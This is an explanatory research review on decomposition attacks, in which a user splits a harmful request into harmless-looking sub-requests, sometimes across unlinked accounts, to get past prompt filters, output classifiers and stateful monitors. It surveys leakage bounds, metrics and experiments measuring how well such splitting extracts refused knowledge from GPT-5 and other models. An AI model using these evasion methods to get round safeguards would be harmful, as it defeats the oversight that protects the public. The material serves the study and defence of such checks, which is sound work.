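# Why prompt filters fail against requests split into harmless parts

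## How prompt filters work and what splitting a request changes

A prompt filter is a classifier that reads a request to an AI system and allows or blocks it before the system answers. Companies that run large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use these filters to deny help with weapons, computer intrusion and other serious harms. A filter can recognize a harmful request only if something in the request reveals the harm. A person who splits a harmful task into several requests, each of which an ordinary user might also send, can combine the answers without submitting anything the filter ought to block. Researchers call this a decomposition attack, and the parts sub-requests. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives an early account of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for one of the company's strongest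 models, lists the threat of users combining permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products into a harmful whole.

### Between the request and the answer

A commercial service applies several checks to a request. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) groups them into refusals trained into the model, classifiers that run around the model, and offline detection.

Developers train the model itself to decline harmful requests, using feedback from human or AI raters. The model applies this training to the text it receives, which is normally the current conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitors for Google's models, calls this the first line of defence but judges it too weak to prevent all misuse. Separate classifiers that check requests and responses have therefore become standard for the most capable models.

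The prompt filter is one of these classifiers. It is often a guard model such as Meta's Llama Guard, which is a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, usually against a written policy. Its only input is the text of the incoming request. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a filter in this position can run while the model is still processing the prompt, so the user notices no delay, and can block a request before any of the answer has gone out. A block doesn't have to end the exchange. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the service passes the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a milder measure, in which the service adds instructions that steer the reply.

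An output filter checks the model's answer, either alone or together with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls the second design an exchange classifier. This classifier assesses the prompt, then checks the response in small batches as the model writes it. Including the request helps because an answer in coded language can look innocent without the question. With either design, the service must delay the text until the check is done or stream it and be unable to take back what the user has already read.

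OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra don't fit these categories exactly. In higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while working) and pause the output if the model seems about to give a harmful answer, while a second check determines whether to resume. In all conversations, a fast classifier flags messages on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and sends them to a slower "safety reasoner", which can block the response.

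Account review is the last layer. OpenAI escalates accounts that pass certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and in some cases to human reviewers, who can restrict or ban them. Unlike a filter on a single message, this review can consider behaviour over time, but the user may already have many of the answers by then.

A harmful request that gets past one safety layer may also get past the next. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote each of 647 harmful requests at three levels of bluntness without changing its aim. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of them in the bluntest wording and 340 in the most indirect. Indirect wording also weakened the filters. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. Of the 21 possible pairs among seven monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would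 have if their failures were independent. These requests were reworded but still whole, so their purpose remained somewhere in the text, whereas splitting a request can remove it.

### A purpose that no part contains

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless analogy in which someone building a robot asks separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The person could ask each question in a separate chat. In the first, they would ask which type of battery delivers a steady current for its weight. In the second, they would ask how much torque a motor needs to move a given load up a slope, and in the third, how to correct a distance sensor whose readings drift.

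Suppose a service prohibits help with building robots, and someone splits a request for that help into three questions, each asked in a separate chat. None of the questions mentions a robot. The owner of an electric bicycle could ask the first, about a battery. Somebody repairing a winch could ask the second, about torque, and a hobbyist measuring the water level in a tank could ask the third. A prompt filter that understood English perfectly would still let each question through, and it would be right to, because blocking the battery question would also turn away the cyclist. Researchers call the cyclist's question a matched benign request, meaning an ordinary user's request for the same thing that the sub-request asks for. An output filter does no better with the second chat, because the answer is only about torque. The model's refusal training has the same limited information. A monitor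 with a record of all three chats could begin to suspect a robot, but it couldn't be sure, because a teacher preparing a physics lesson might ask the same three questions.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a user with a harmful intent h who sends a sequence of sub-requests q₁, …, qₖ that can accomplish h together, though no single qᵢ can. This definition is a little loose, because it also covers sub-requests that are easy to catch. A request for "the second half of the robot's assembly plan" would not accomplish the forbidden project by itself, but it names the robot, and any competent filter would stop it. Sun and colleagues add three conditions. The service must refuse the task when someone asks for it directly. The attacker's own local model must be unable to complete the task without the service, since otherwise the attack gains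 nothing. And each sub-request must be one that a classifier *should* allow when it has only that request to judge. Under this last condition, the filter is not making a mistake when it lets a sub-request through, a point that the formal work on information leakage makes precise.

Studies differ in where the parts are combined. Pramod and colleagues place the whole sequence in one conversation with an agent, a language model that can call tools such as email, so a monitor can read the complete record. Liao and colleagues spread the sub-requests over unconnected sessions and combine the answers outside the model. Sun and colleagues also have the attacker use accounts that the service cannot link to one another. The same definition covers all three settings, but each leaves the defender with less evidence than the one before.

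### Attacks that look similar

OpenAI describes a jailbreak as an adversarial prompt designed to get around refusal training and draw out harmful help. Glukhov and colleagues call the jailbreaker a "security adversary", who succeeds if the model produces an output from a forbidden set and fails otherwise. An "inferential adversary" wants knowledge, and succeeds to the degree that the model's answers bring that person closer to a forbidden conclusion, even though each answer may be permissible.

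Hiding forbidden words inside one prompt is easily confused with decomposition, because both split the request into pieces. In what Cunningham and colleagues call a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters fragments of a harmful question through a long and otherwise innocent text, and the model reassembles the question and answers it. Unlike in decomposition, all the fragments are in a single prompt, the model assembles them, and its output is a forbidden answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often become detectable once the model starts to respond, so a filter that reads the response along with the prompt has another chance to catch them.

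In gradual escalation, the attacker stays in one conversation and adjusts each message based on the previous reply. OpenAI tests its models against automated attackers that do this and scores the responses by whether they could meaningfully help with a harmful request. The objective is spread over many turns, as in decomposition, so a filter that reads only the newest message may well miss it. But the conversation leads to an answer that the system should not give, and an output filter could catch that answer.

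In a decomposition attack, every answer can be permissible on its own, but some actual attacks include a harmful step. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the agent takes actions as well as answering questions, and at some step in each harmful run it commits to something harmful, which gives a monitor that reads its actions something to detect.

Reworded requests and split requests call for different remedies. Rewording works by causing the filter to misclassify a request, and training can reduce such errors. Karne retrained a guard model on the same requests at every level of bluntness, along with harmless counterparts. Among requests that the model it protects would answer, the share the guard caught rose from 24% to 89%. When each part of a split request is correctly labeled "safe" on its own, there is no classification error for training to correct. Training the filter to flag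 those parts anyway would also teach it to flag people who ask for harmless reasons, like the cyclist.

### Three kinds of evidence

Pramod and colleagues describe any monitor by which part of the record it reads, when it makes a judgement, and how it turns what it reads into a suspicion score. Defences against split requests differ most in which part of the record they read.

Input-side defences judge the current request. They include prompt filters and probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's activations as it processes the prompt. Output-side defences judge the answer before the user receives it, either alone or together with the request. This helps when a vague question produces a dangerously specific answer, but it helps less when the answer seems as harmless as the question.

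The third family, intent inference, estimates the purpose behind a request from its context or from other requests. It usually uses a stateful monitor, which judges the current request against a record of earlier ones. The monitor must determine which requests belong together. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the provider can trace every request to one user, while Liao and colleagues search past traffic for requests that seem to serve the same hidden goal. Linking can fail for simple technical reasons. For example, OpenAI's monitor for unauthorised actions by its own agents cannot connect API requests that lack a persistent conversation identifier. A stateful monitor may also examine answers, so the families overlap in practice, but intent inference always adds evidence from outside the current exchange.

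### How researchers measure success and failure

Suppose a researcher takes 50 harmful tasks, splits each into four sub-requests and sends them to a guarded service. The attack success rate is the share of tasks the attacker completes, so 30 out of 50 gives 60%. Much of the older literature used the term for the share of attempts that force an explicitly forbidden output. Glukhov and colleagues observe that an attacker can obtain useful knowledge and still score zero by that measure. The completion rate, in turn, overstates the service's contribution if the attacker could have completed some tasks without it. Brown and colleagues therefore subtract the success rate of a weak, unguarded model working alone and call the difference misuse uplift. If the weak model completes 10 of the 50 tasks, the uplift is 40 percentage points.

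The refusal rate is the share of tasks on which the system declines at least one request. If the service declines something in 25 of the 50 tasks, the rate is 50%. If the attacker still completes 30 tasks, at least five of them must have succeeded despite a refusal. This is possible because the attacker may not need every part, or may find enough in a partial answer. The rate depends heavily on whether one counts tasks or single answers. Liao and colleagues counted single answers, five to a task, and found no full or partial refusal in about 90% of them across eight models. If refusals were independent of one another, roughly 42% of tasks would still include at least one. Cunningham and colleagues use "refusal rate" differently, to mean the share of ordinary traffic that their classifiers block.

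Recall is the share of attacks that a defence catches, so a monitor that flags 35 out of 50 attacks has a recall of 70%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests or conversations that it flags, so a monitor that flags 10 out of 1,000 has a rate of 1%. Because attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than caught attacks. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations are attacks, a monitor with these rates would catch 70 attacks and flag 999 harmless conversations, or about 14 for every attack it catches.

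The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless requests the researcher counts. Sun and colleagues measure it separately for matched benign requests, which resemble an attacker's, and for unrelated background traffic. A defence that blocks 30% of matched requests and 0.1% of everything else would have a combined rate of only 0.7% if matched requests made up 2% of harmless traffic. The combined rate alone would hide how often the defence blocks people whose harmless questions resemble an attacker's.

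AUC (or AUROC, for the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate) is the probability that a detector scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. If two harmful items score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the harmful item scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5. When Brown and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on single prompts, its AUC was 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on sub-requests.

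A high AUC does not guarantee a useful filter, because a service has to choose a single threshold. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chatbot use. The guard model WildGuard had an AUC of 0.96 on the indirectly worded requests, but it flagged only 54% of them at that threshold. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues also report recall with the false-positive rate capped at 10%. Karne used 1%, so the two sets of recall figures are not directly comparable.

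## Formal arguments that single messages do not reveal a combined purpose

The three questions about the robot would pass even a perfect prompt filter. Two groups of researchers have formalized this observation. Glukhov and colleagues measure how much a permitted answer reveals and what is lost by limiting that amount. Liao and colleagues study how the risk from combined answers changes as models improve. The oldest argument, from 2023, concerns what any filter can determine from a single text.

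### What a filter can determine from one text

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) describe a filter as a function that leaves permitted text unchanged and replaces forbidden text, for example with an apology. Its rule can be syntactic, such as a list of banned words, or semantic, based on the text's meaning. Guard models apply semantic rules.

Some texts are computer programs, and the meaning of a program is what it does when it runs. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program could carry out a long calculation and print the robot's assembly plan if the calculation ever ends. To label this program correctly, a filter would have to determine whether the calculation ends, and no general method can do this for every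 calculation. So no semantic filter can label all programs correctly, whether it reads requests or answers.

The theorem is a weaker limit than it sounds. It concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it does not strictly apply to real machines and texts of limited length. They point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is also hard in practice. But the theorem does not rule out a filter that errs only on unusual programs, and Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) concede in *Position*, the conference version of the same paper, that attackers may not be able to find such cases reliably.

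Another argument in the 2023 paper does hold for texts of limited length. Suppose a model can rewrite its answer in any cipher that the user describes, and the filter reads only the answer. Any innocent-looking text could then be an encoded forbidden text, so the filter can be sure of stopping forbidden content only by blocking everything. This proof does not apply to an exchange classifier, which also reads the request and may find the cipher there. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved a related limit for prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect, though their proof relies on cryptographic assumptions and specially constructed models.

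All of these results depend on a text whose meaning the filter cannot determine, but a decomposition attack can work even when the filter fully interprets every sub-request.

### Assembling permitted pieces

Glukhov and colleagues call their version of decomposition a "mosaic prompt". They write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ),

where e₁ to eₙ are permitted pieces and S is the structure, meaning the knowledge of how the pieces fit together. The user requests each piece in a separate conversation and keeps S private. The service may have an exact definition of which texts it forbids, but it can apply that definition only to the pieces. Glukhov and colleagues note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his fiction, where several robots each performed a step that seemed innocent and together harmed a person. A monitor that brings conversations together, like the retrieval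 system that Liao and colleagues built, has more to go on, although Sun and colleagues derive limits for monitors that cannot link accounts.

In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues call defence against mosaic prompts futile in most cases, because a filter cannot determine what larger whole each piece belongs to. Any forbidden text can be split into permitted pieces, since every text consists of letters and a provider must allow a useful model to output single letters. They acknowledge that this extreme case exposes a weakness in the argument, because a user who knows which letters to request, and in what order, already has the text. The attack is worthwhile only if the structure is easy to know and the pieces are hard to produce. For example, most people could guess that a robot needs a battery, a motor and some sensors, but fewer could calculate the torque. The permitted answers help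 much less when the hard part is fitting the pieces together.

A provider could in principle avoid the problem by approving every possible request and answer in advance and then checking all the combinations. The model would become a lookup table, and even a small table would have too many combinations to check. A list of 1,000 approved answers contains about 8 trillion different groups of five.

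### Measuring what an answer gives away

The mosaic argument shows that a whole can be forbidden even when every part is permitted, but it does not measure how much each part helps the attacker. Glukhov and colleagues provide a measure in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*. They represent the attacker, whom they call an inferential adversary, by the probabilities the attacker assigns to possible answers.

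Let q be the forbidden question, a\* its correct answer, and h the record of everything the attacker has asked the service and received in reply. The attacker gives the correct answer a probability of p(a\*|q) before using the service and p(a\*|h,q) afterwards. The "impermissible information leakage" is

p(a\*|h,q) × log [p(a\*|h,q) / p(a\*|q)].

Suppose the forbidden question is which of four motors will carry the robot up a ramp. An attacker who is guessing gives the right motor a probability of 25%. If a few permitted answers about torque raise this to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln(3.6), or about 1.15. Multiplying by the final probability keeps small probabilities from counting too much. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% are both ninefold, so the logarithm is the same for both, but the leakages are about 0.02 and 1.98.

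If a question has several forbidden answers, the measure adds up the leakage for each of them. It ignores permitted conclusions because an attacker who becomes convinced of something harmless has gained nothing the provider needs to prevent. Mutual information, the usual measure of how much one thing reveals about another, includes permitted conclusions as well.

Glukhov and colleagues tested the measure on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security. A small language model acted as the attacker, sending up to six requests to a guarded Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The first version of the test used 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that Llama Guard 3 flags when asked directly. With Mistral-7B as the attacker, decomposition leaked 0.95 on average in biology, about what would result if the attacker's confidence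 in an answer rose from 25% to 81%. PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting its prompt, leaked 0.43. The safety filters flagged 0.34 interactions per decomposition attack and 1.15 per jailbreak. Decomposition also leaked more in the other three pairings of attacker model and subject, but the difference for Mistral-7B in chemistry could easily have been chance (p = 0.32).

In the conference version, Glukhov and colleagues extended the test to 744 questions, four guarded models and three attacker models. Decomposition again extracted more information than PAIR, even from a model they had trained to forget hazardous material. But the stakes were modest, because domain experts did not consider the WMDP questions explicitly dangerous and the attacker only had to choose among four answers, which is much easier than producing a working plan.

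### The cost of limiting leakage

A provider that wants to guarantee a limit on leakage needs a procedure between the model and the user that can change or withhold replies, which Glukhov and colleagues call a censorship mechanism. The mechanism meets their condition for k requests and a limit ε if the expected leakage from all k replies together, averaged over the replies it might return, is at most ε. This must hold for every choice of k requests and for every attacker in a given set, however much each attacker knows at the start.

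Nobody can check every combination of k requests, so Glukhov and colleagues begin with a mechanism that ensures each reply, taken alone, leaks at most ε. If an attacker uses separate conversations, the mechanism cannot take earlier replies into account. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the total leakage is then at most kε plus a term for how strongly the replies depend on one another. If that term is zero, ten replies that each leak at most 0.1 leak at most 1 in total. An actual attacker may learn far less than this upper bound.

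How replies depend on one another can matter more than anything in the replies themselves. Suppose someone wants to hide the digit 7. They pick a random digit, say 4, and then choose a second digit, 3, so that the two add up to 7 (if a sum exceeds 9, only its last digit counts). A reader who sees only one of these digits learns nothing about the secret, because every value from 0 to 9 remains equally likely, but a reader who sees both can add them to recover it. If each digit is sent in a separate reply, each reply has a leakage of zero, while the pair has a leakage of ln(10), or about 2.3. A limit on the leakage of single replies, however strict, therefore does not limit what they reveal together unless something also restricts how they depend on one another.

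Glukhov and colleagues give an example of a mechanism that meets the condition, adapted from a technique that protects the privacy of survey respondents. The service returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise sends an empty reply. It calculates t by dividing ε by the largest expected leakage that any single answer could cause. If that leakage is 1.15, as in the motor example, and the provider sets ε at 0.115, the service answers one request in ten. To keep the total for ten requests at 0.115, it would have to answer only one in a hundred. Empty replies are useless to ordinary users, so they lose a share of the service's value equal to the share of requests that get an empty reply. The probability of an answer is the same for every user, so the cyclist with the battery question gets one no more often than the robot builder.

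A cleverer mechanism might waste fewer answers, but it would face a limit too. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the information an ordinary user gains from a reply cannot exceed the sum of three quantities:

- the leakage limit ε;
- the uncertainty that would remain about the user's own question if the forbidden answer were known;
- the amount by which the reply makes the attacker more confident of permitted conclusions.

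A historian who asks about medieval trade loses little under this bound. Someone could know everything about building the robot and still know nothing about medieval trade, so the remaining uncertainty is large. The cyclist loses more, because the robot plan already contains the battery facts that would answer the cyclist's question, which leaves the remaining uncertainty close to zero. The loss therefore falls mostly on people who send matched benign requests.

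Glukhov and colleagues compare this with the history of data privacy. Organisations once tried to anonymise databases by removing names, but researchers could still identify people from unusual combinations of the remaining details. That failure led to differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to published data and so makes the data less accurate. In both fields, guaranteeing protection against the worst case reduces usefulness. A provider that aims only to stop most attackers may lose less usefulness, but these theorems do not show how much less.

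### How the risk changes as models improve

Liao and colleagues leave the individual attacker's beliefs aside and compare the deployed model with an idealised one. Their theorem uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The size of the deployed model |
| k | The number of sub-requests |
| Pₙ | The deployed model's answer distribution: how likely it is to give each possible answer to an allowed request |
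| P\* | The reference answer distribution: the one that training would produce with unlimited data and a large enough model |
| Δ | The excess loss: how much worse Pₙ predicts the reference answers than P\* itself does, averaged over allowed requests |
| C | The composer, a person or model that turns the k answers into one result |
| F | The set of forbidden results |
| Rₙ | The combined risk of the deployed model: the probability that C produces a result in F from its answers |
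| R\* | The same probability when the answers come from P\* |

The theorem is

|Rₙ − R\*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

With k = 5 sub-requests and an excess loss of Δ = 0.02, √(kΔ/2) is about 0.22. If the reference answers would lead to a forbidden result 60% of the time, the deployed model's answers must do so between about 38% and 82% of the time.

The proof starts from the fact that the excess loss equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between the reference answers and the deployed model's answers. The model answers the sub-requests independently in separate sessions, so the divergences add up to kΔ. Combining the answers cannot increase the divergence, because the composer applies the same procedure to both sets. By Pinsker's inequality, if two distributions have a divergence of D, their probabilities for any event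 differ by at most √(D/2). The probabilities of a forbidden result therefore differ by at most √(kΔ/2).

The service allows every request in the theorem, so a prompt filter can affect the result only by removing requests from the allowed set.

Larger models usually have a lower excess loss, Δ, but Liao and colleagues explicitly reject the conclusion that they must therefore be riskier. A lower Δ pulls the deployed model's risk towards R\*, which can mean lowering the risk as well as raising it. For example, if R\* is 30% and k = 5, a small model with Δ = 0.1 could have any risk up to 80%, say 60%. A larger model with Δ = 0.001 must have a risk between 25% and 35%, which is an improvement. The guaranteed minimum risk does rise with scale, from zero for the small model to 25% for the large one. If the reference answers don't contain the ingredients of a forbidden result, R\* is zero and a better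 model's risk comes closer to zero.

Δ is also likely to be larger for real answers than the 0.02 in the example, because it measures the excess loss over a whole answer, which adds up across tokens (words or parts of words). With five sub-requests, the bound reaches 1 when Δ is 0.4, at which point it rules nothing out. A 200-token answer reaches that Δ with an excess loss of only 0.002 per token, which a real model could easily exceed. Developers also train chat models to refuse some requests and to write in a certain style, which deliberately moves them away from the distribution of their original training data. The theorem still holds for such a model, but Δ need not shrink as the model grows.

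### Recovering instructions withheld from training

To test the idea behind the theorem, Liao and colleagues trained small language models on a corpus they controlled. They took 100 everyday instructions from the website WikiHow and used Google's Gemma 3 27B to break each one into separate facts. They added the facts to ordinary web text and left the instructions out. The models had three layers and differed only in width, from 32 to 512 internal dimensions. At intervals during training, Liao and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the missing instructions.

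The wider models predicted them better. No complete instruction had appeared in training, so memorising the text cannot explain the result. Liao and colleagues interpret it as recovery from scattered evidence, the same process that would let a model supply the parts of a forbidden plan it had never seen in full.

The experiment's support for this interpretation depends on its control, which the paper describes in two ways. According to the main text, the control was a different set of 100 instructions whose facts were also in the corpus. Wider models had a larger advantage on the original set, but if both sets had supporting facts, that advantage cannot show that the facts helped. The original set may have suited wider models better for other reasons. According to the appendix, one group of models trained on the facts for the original set, another trained on the facts for the second set,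 and both were tested on the original instructions. That comparison would isolate the effect of having the right facts, although some of the effect could still come from vocabulary that the facts and the instructions share.

"Recovery" also has a narrow meaning here. At each point, the models received the correct text so far, and the score reflected how much probability they gave to the next token. They did not write out the instructions. Liao and colleagues relate this score to risk by showing that the probability of producing a particular forbidden text is at least e⁻ᴸ, where L is the total loss on that text. For a 50-token instruction with a loss of 1 per token, this minimum is about 2 in 10²². The experiment is evidence that width helps a model piece facts together, but not that any of these models could have produced a usable instruction. Liao and colleagues also compared full-size pretrained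 models on 600 harmful intents, which is a more realistic but less controlled test.

### What the proofs take for granted

In Liao and colleagues' theorem, the composer can be anyone, including an expert who already knows the forbidden plan and ignores the answers. With such an expert, the combined risk is 100% for every model and the theorem holds with a gap of zero, although the service has contributed nothing. A high combined risk therefore does not imply a high misuse uplift. Measuring the uplift requires knowing what the composer could do without the service.

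The leakage measure includes this comparison. A helper model that is already 90% sure of the right answer and ends up 95% sure has a leakage of only 0.05. In their tests, Glukhov and colleagues left out questions on which the helper was nearly certain from the start, and they calculated success rates only from questions it had first answered wrongly. This baseline is sensible, but a stricter one would let the helper answer its own sub-questions or look them up in a textbook, since some of its improvement may come from working through the problem in steps and not from the larger model's knowledge.

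In the WikiHow experiment, the pieces were sufficient by design, because Liao and colleagues told Gemma to produce facts from which a reader could reconstruct the original instruction. Glukhov and colleagues' helper models had to find the pieces themselves and often failed. Many of the computer-security questions depended on a passage of code, which the helper left out of its sub-questions, so the larger model could not analyse it. The answer to some chemistry questions was a single fact that no set of simpler questions would lead to, and the helper just repeated the original question. Better helpers would leave out necessary code less often, but no helper could break down a question about a fact that does not follow from other facts.

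The theorem on combined risk also assumes that the attacker chooses all the sub-requests before seeing any answers. The helpers in Glukhov and colleagues' tests sent questions in two rounds and could use the first answers to choose later questions. The bound does not cover attackers who adapt like this, and they may do better than those with a fixed list.

### Why a proof cannot show how often attacks occur

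None of these results estimates how many people attempt a decomposition attack. Rice's theorem establishes that any filter fails on some programs, but not whether anyone will submit one. The leakage guarantee has to hold against the most capable attacker in a set, even if no such person uses the service. Combined risk is a probability per attempt. If it is 60%, a service that faces ten attempts a year can expect six forbidden results, and one that faces 10,000 can expect 6,000. The theorem applies equally to both. Liao and colleagues note that estimating prevalence would require privacy-sensitive logs from deployed services, which they did not have.

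## Controlled tests on text models

Tests on working models can measure how often an attacker who splits a task gets a usable result, and how much of that result comes from the guarded model. The proofs leave both questions open. In most of these tests, a small language model acts as the attacker and a large one acts as the guarded service. The results depend heavily on which tasks and which small model the researchers use.

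### Two models that each fail alone

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that many harmful tasks combine a hard but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A strong model with safeguards will do the hard part, and a weak model without them can do the easy part. A developer who tests each model separately could conclude that both are safe, the first because it refuses and the second because it isn't capable enough.

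One test used 300 programming tasks that called for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus almost always refused, and Meta's Llama 2 70B usually complied but did the job badly. Neither model alone succeeded on more than about 3% of the tasks. When Opus wrote the ordinary program and Llama added the flaw, the success rate was 43%. When a single model did both steps separately, Llama succeeded 3% of the time and Opus never did. The attacker controlled the model that added the flaw, so a prompt filter in front of Opus would have received only a request for an ordinary program.

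The gain varied with the weak model. Mistral 7B went from 24% alone to 50% with Opus, but Llama 2 13B went only from 0% to 4%. Claude 3 Opus wrote the tasks, and GPT-4 judged whether each program worked and contained the flaw. No security expert checked the tasks or the judgments. Jones and colleagues argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for these weaknesses to explain. Brown and colleagues object that the paper's example tasks are a poor test of whether splitting gets past a safeguard, because later models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do not refuse them. They also point out that the study did not compare splitting with jailbreaks.

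### Questions that a guarded model refuses

For that comparison, Brown and colleagues needed questions on which an attack could clearly succeed or fail, and they found existing collections unsuitable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions, which Glukhov and colleagues had used, without refusing, so an attacker would have no reason to split them. On the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, most models, including weak ones, scored above 80% after a simple jailbreak. This left little room for a strong model to improve the results.

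Brown and colleagues therefore built a pipeline called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, which keeps a question only if it meets three conditions:

- Guarded models refuse it. Otherwise the attacker has no safeguard to get past.
- Weak models cannot answer it. Otherwise the attacker does not need the guarded model.
- Strong models that are willing to answer can do so. Otherwise a failed attack might only mean that the question was too hard.

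Brown and colleagues generated candidate questions by asking GPT-4.1 to turn WMDP questions into more harmful ones on the same topics, and it complied with many of these requests. The paper's main text reports 4,800 candidates, of which they kept the 4,042 on which DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all chose the same answer. Dropping the questions that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were willing to answer left 1,227. They then kept only those that two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the candidates. The appendix instead reports 7,500 candidates in three rounds, which yielded 57 questions, seven of which were dropped because they were too similar to others.

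The "correct" answer to each of these questions is the one on which the three models agreed, not one written by an expert, so the test rewards any misconception that all three share. GPT-4.1, one of the three, also wrote the questions. Two results suggest that the answer key is mostly sound, though neither verifies any single answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not one of the three, matched the key on up to 89% of the questions. Across ten models, scores on the new questions closely tracked general ability in biology (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match), while WMDP scores hardly did (0.11).

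### GPT-5 and o3-mini under attack

Brown and colleagues write misuse uplift as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where T is a set of harmful tasks and the two rates are the attacker's success with the strong model's help and the weak model's success alone. The attacker's weak model was Qwen2.5-7B, which did about as well on the 50 questions as guessing would, or 25% with four choices.

They compared splitting with four jailbreaks and allowed each method twelve calls to the strong model per question. In the decomposition attack, Qwen wrote the sub-requests, the strong model answered them, and Qwen used the answers to make its choice. A second version of the attack used a copy of Qwen with extra training in splitting questions. The paper first appeared in June 2025, and a later revision added GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August. This table gives the percentage of questions answered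 correctly:

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of the four jailbreaks | Decomposition | Decomposition with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 45.3 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 41.6 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 52.8 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 52.0 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
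| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 81.2 |

The advantage of decomposition was clearest with GPT-5, which refused nearly all direct requests and resisted the jailbreaks well. Splitting the requests still let the attacker get about half of the answers right. The attacker scored 20 points above guessing with the ordinary splitter and 26 points above it with the trained one.

Part of the gap between jailbreaks and decomposition comes from the scoring. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a jailbreak that mostly draws refusals can score below the 25% expected from guessing, as all four did against GPT-5. The decomposition attack is less affected because Qwen still picks an answer when GPT-5 refuses to help. If the jailbreaker also guessed after every refusal, the best jailbreak would score at most about 39%, assuming all its failures were refusals. Decomposition would then still lead by 6 to 12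 points, compared with 27 to 32 in the published figures.

Brown and colleagues also ran the stricter baseline that Glukhov and colleagues' tests lacked. Qwen scored between 28% and 33% when it answered its own sub-requests without a strong model. Using GPT-5's answers instead raised the score by roughly 12 to 23 points.

On o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, the jailbreaks scored between 84% and 86%, and both versions of decomposition scored slightly less. o3-mini answered 78% of the questions correctly when asked directly, so neither method had many refusals to get around. Splitting also makes a correct answer harder to reach, because the strong model never sees the whole question and the weak model has to draw the conclusion. On WMDP, where strong models refuse almost nothing, Brown and colleagues found that splitting a question gave worse results than asking it directly. Decomposition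 therefore helps an attacker get knowledge from a guarded model only when the model would otherwise refuse to provide it.

Decomposition was the better attack on GPT-5 because GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks as well as direct requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, almost as few as GPT-5, but the best jailbreak worked as well on it as the trained splitter. If developers keep improving resistance to jailbreaks, attackers will have more reason to split requests instead. The best attack on GPT-5 still succeeded on fewer questions (51%) than the best attack on o3-mini, an older and smaller model (86%), which suggests that GPT-5's safeguards had some effect.

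The sub-requests in this test were also less harmless than the robot builder's three questions. GPT-5 answered only 48% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%. Many apparently still looked harmful enough to refuse, so they don't meet Sun and colleagues' condition that a classifier ought to allow each one. The attack still worked because it didn't need answers to all of them.

### How much the weak model matters

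Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in place of Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the questions correctly alone and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B scored 73% with or without help, though it had voted on the answer key, which may have raised its score. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34% to 71% with help, but its score alone was low partly because it refused some questions. An attacker could remove those refusals with a little extra training, and much of the apparent gain might then disappear.

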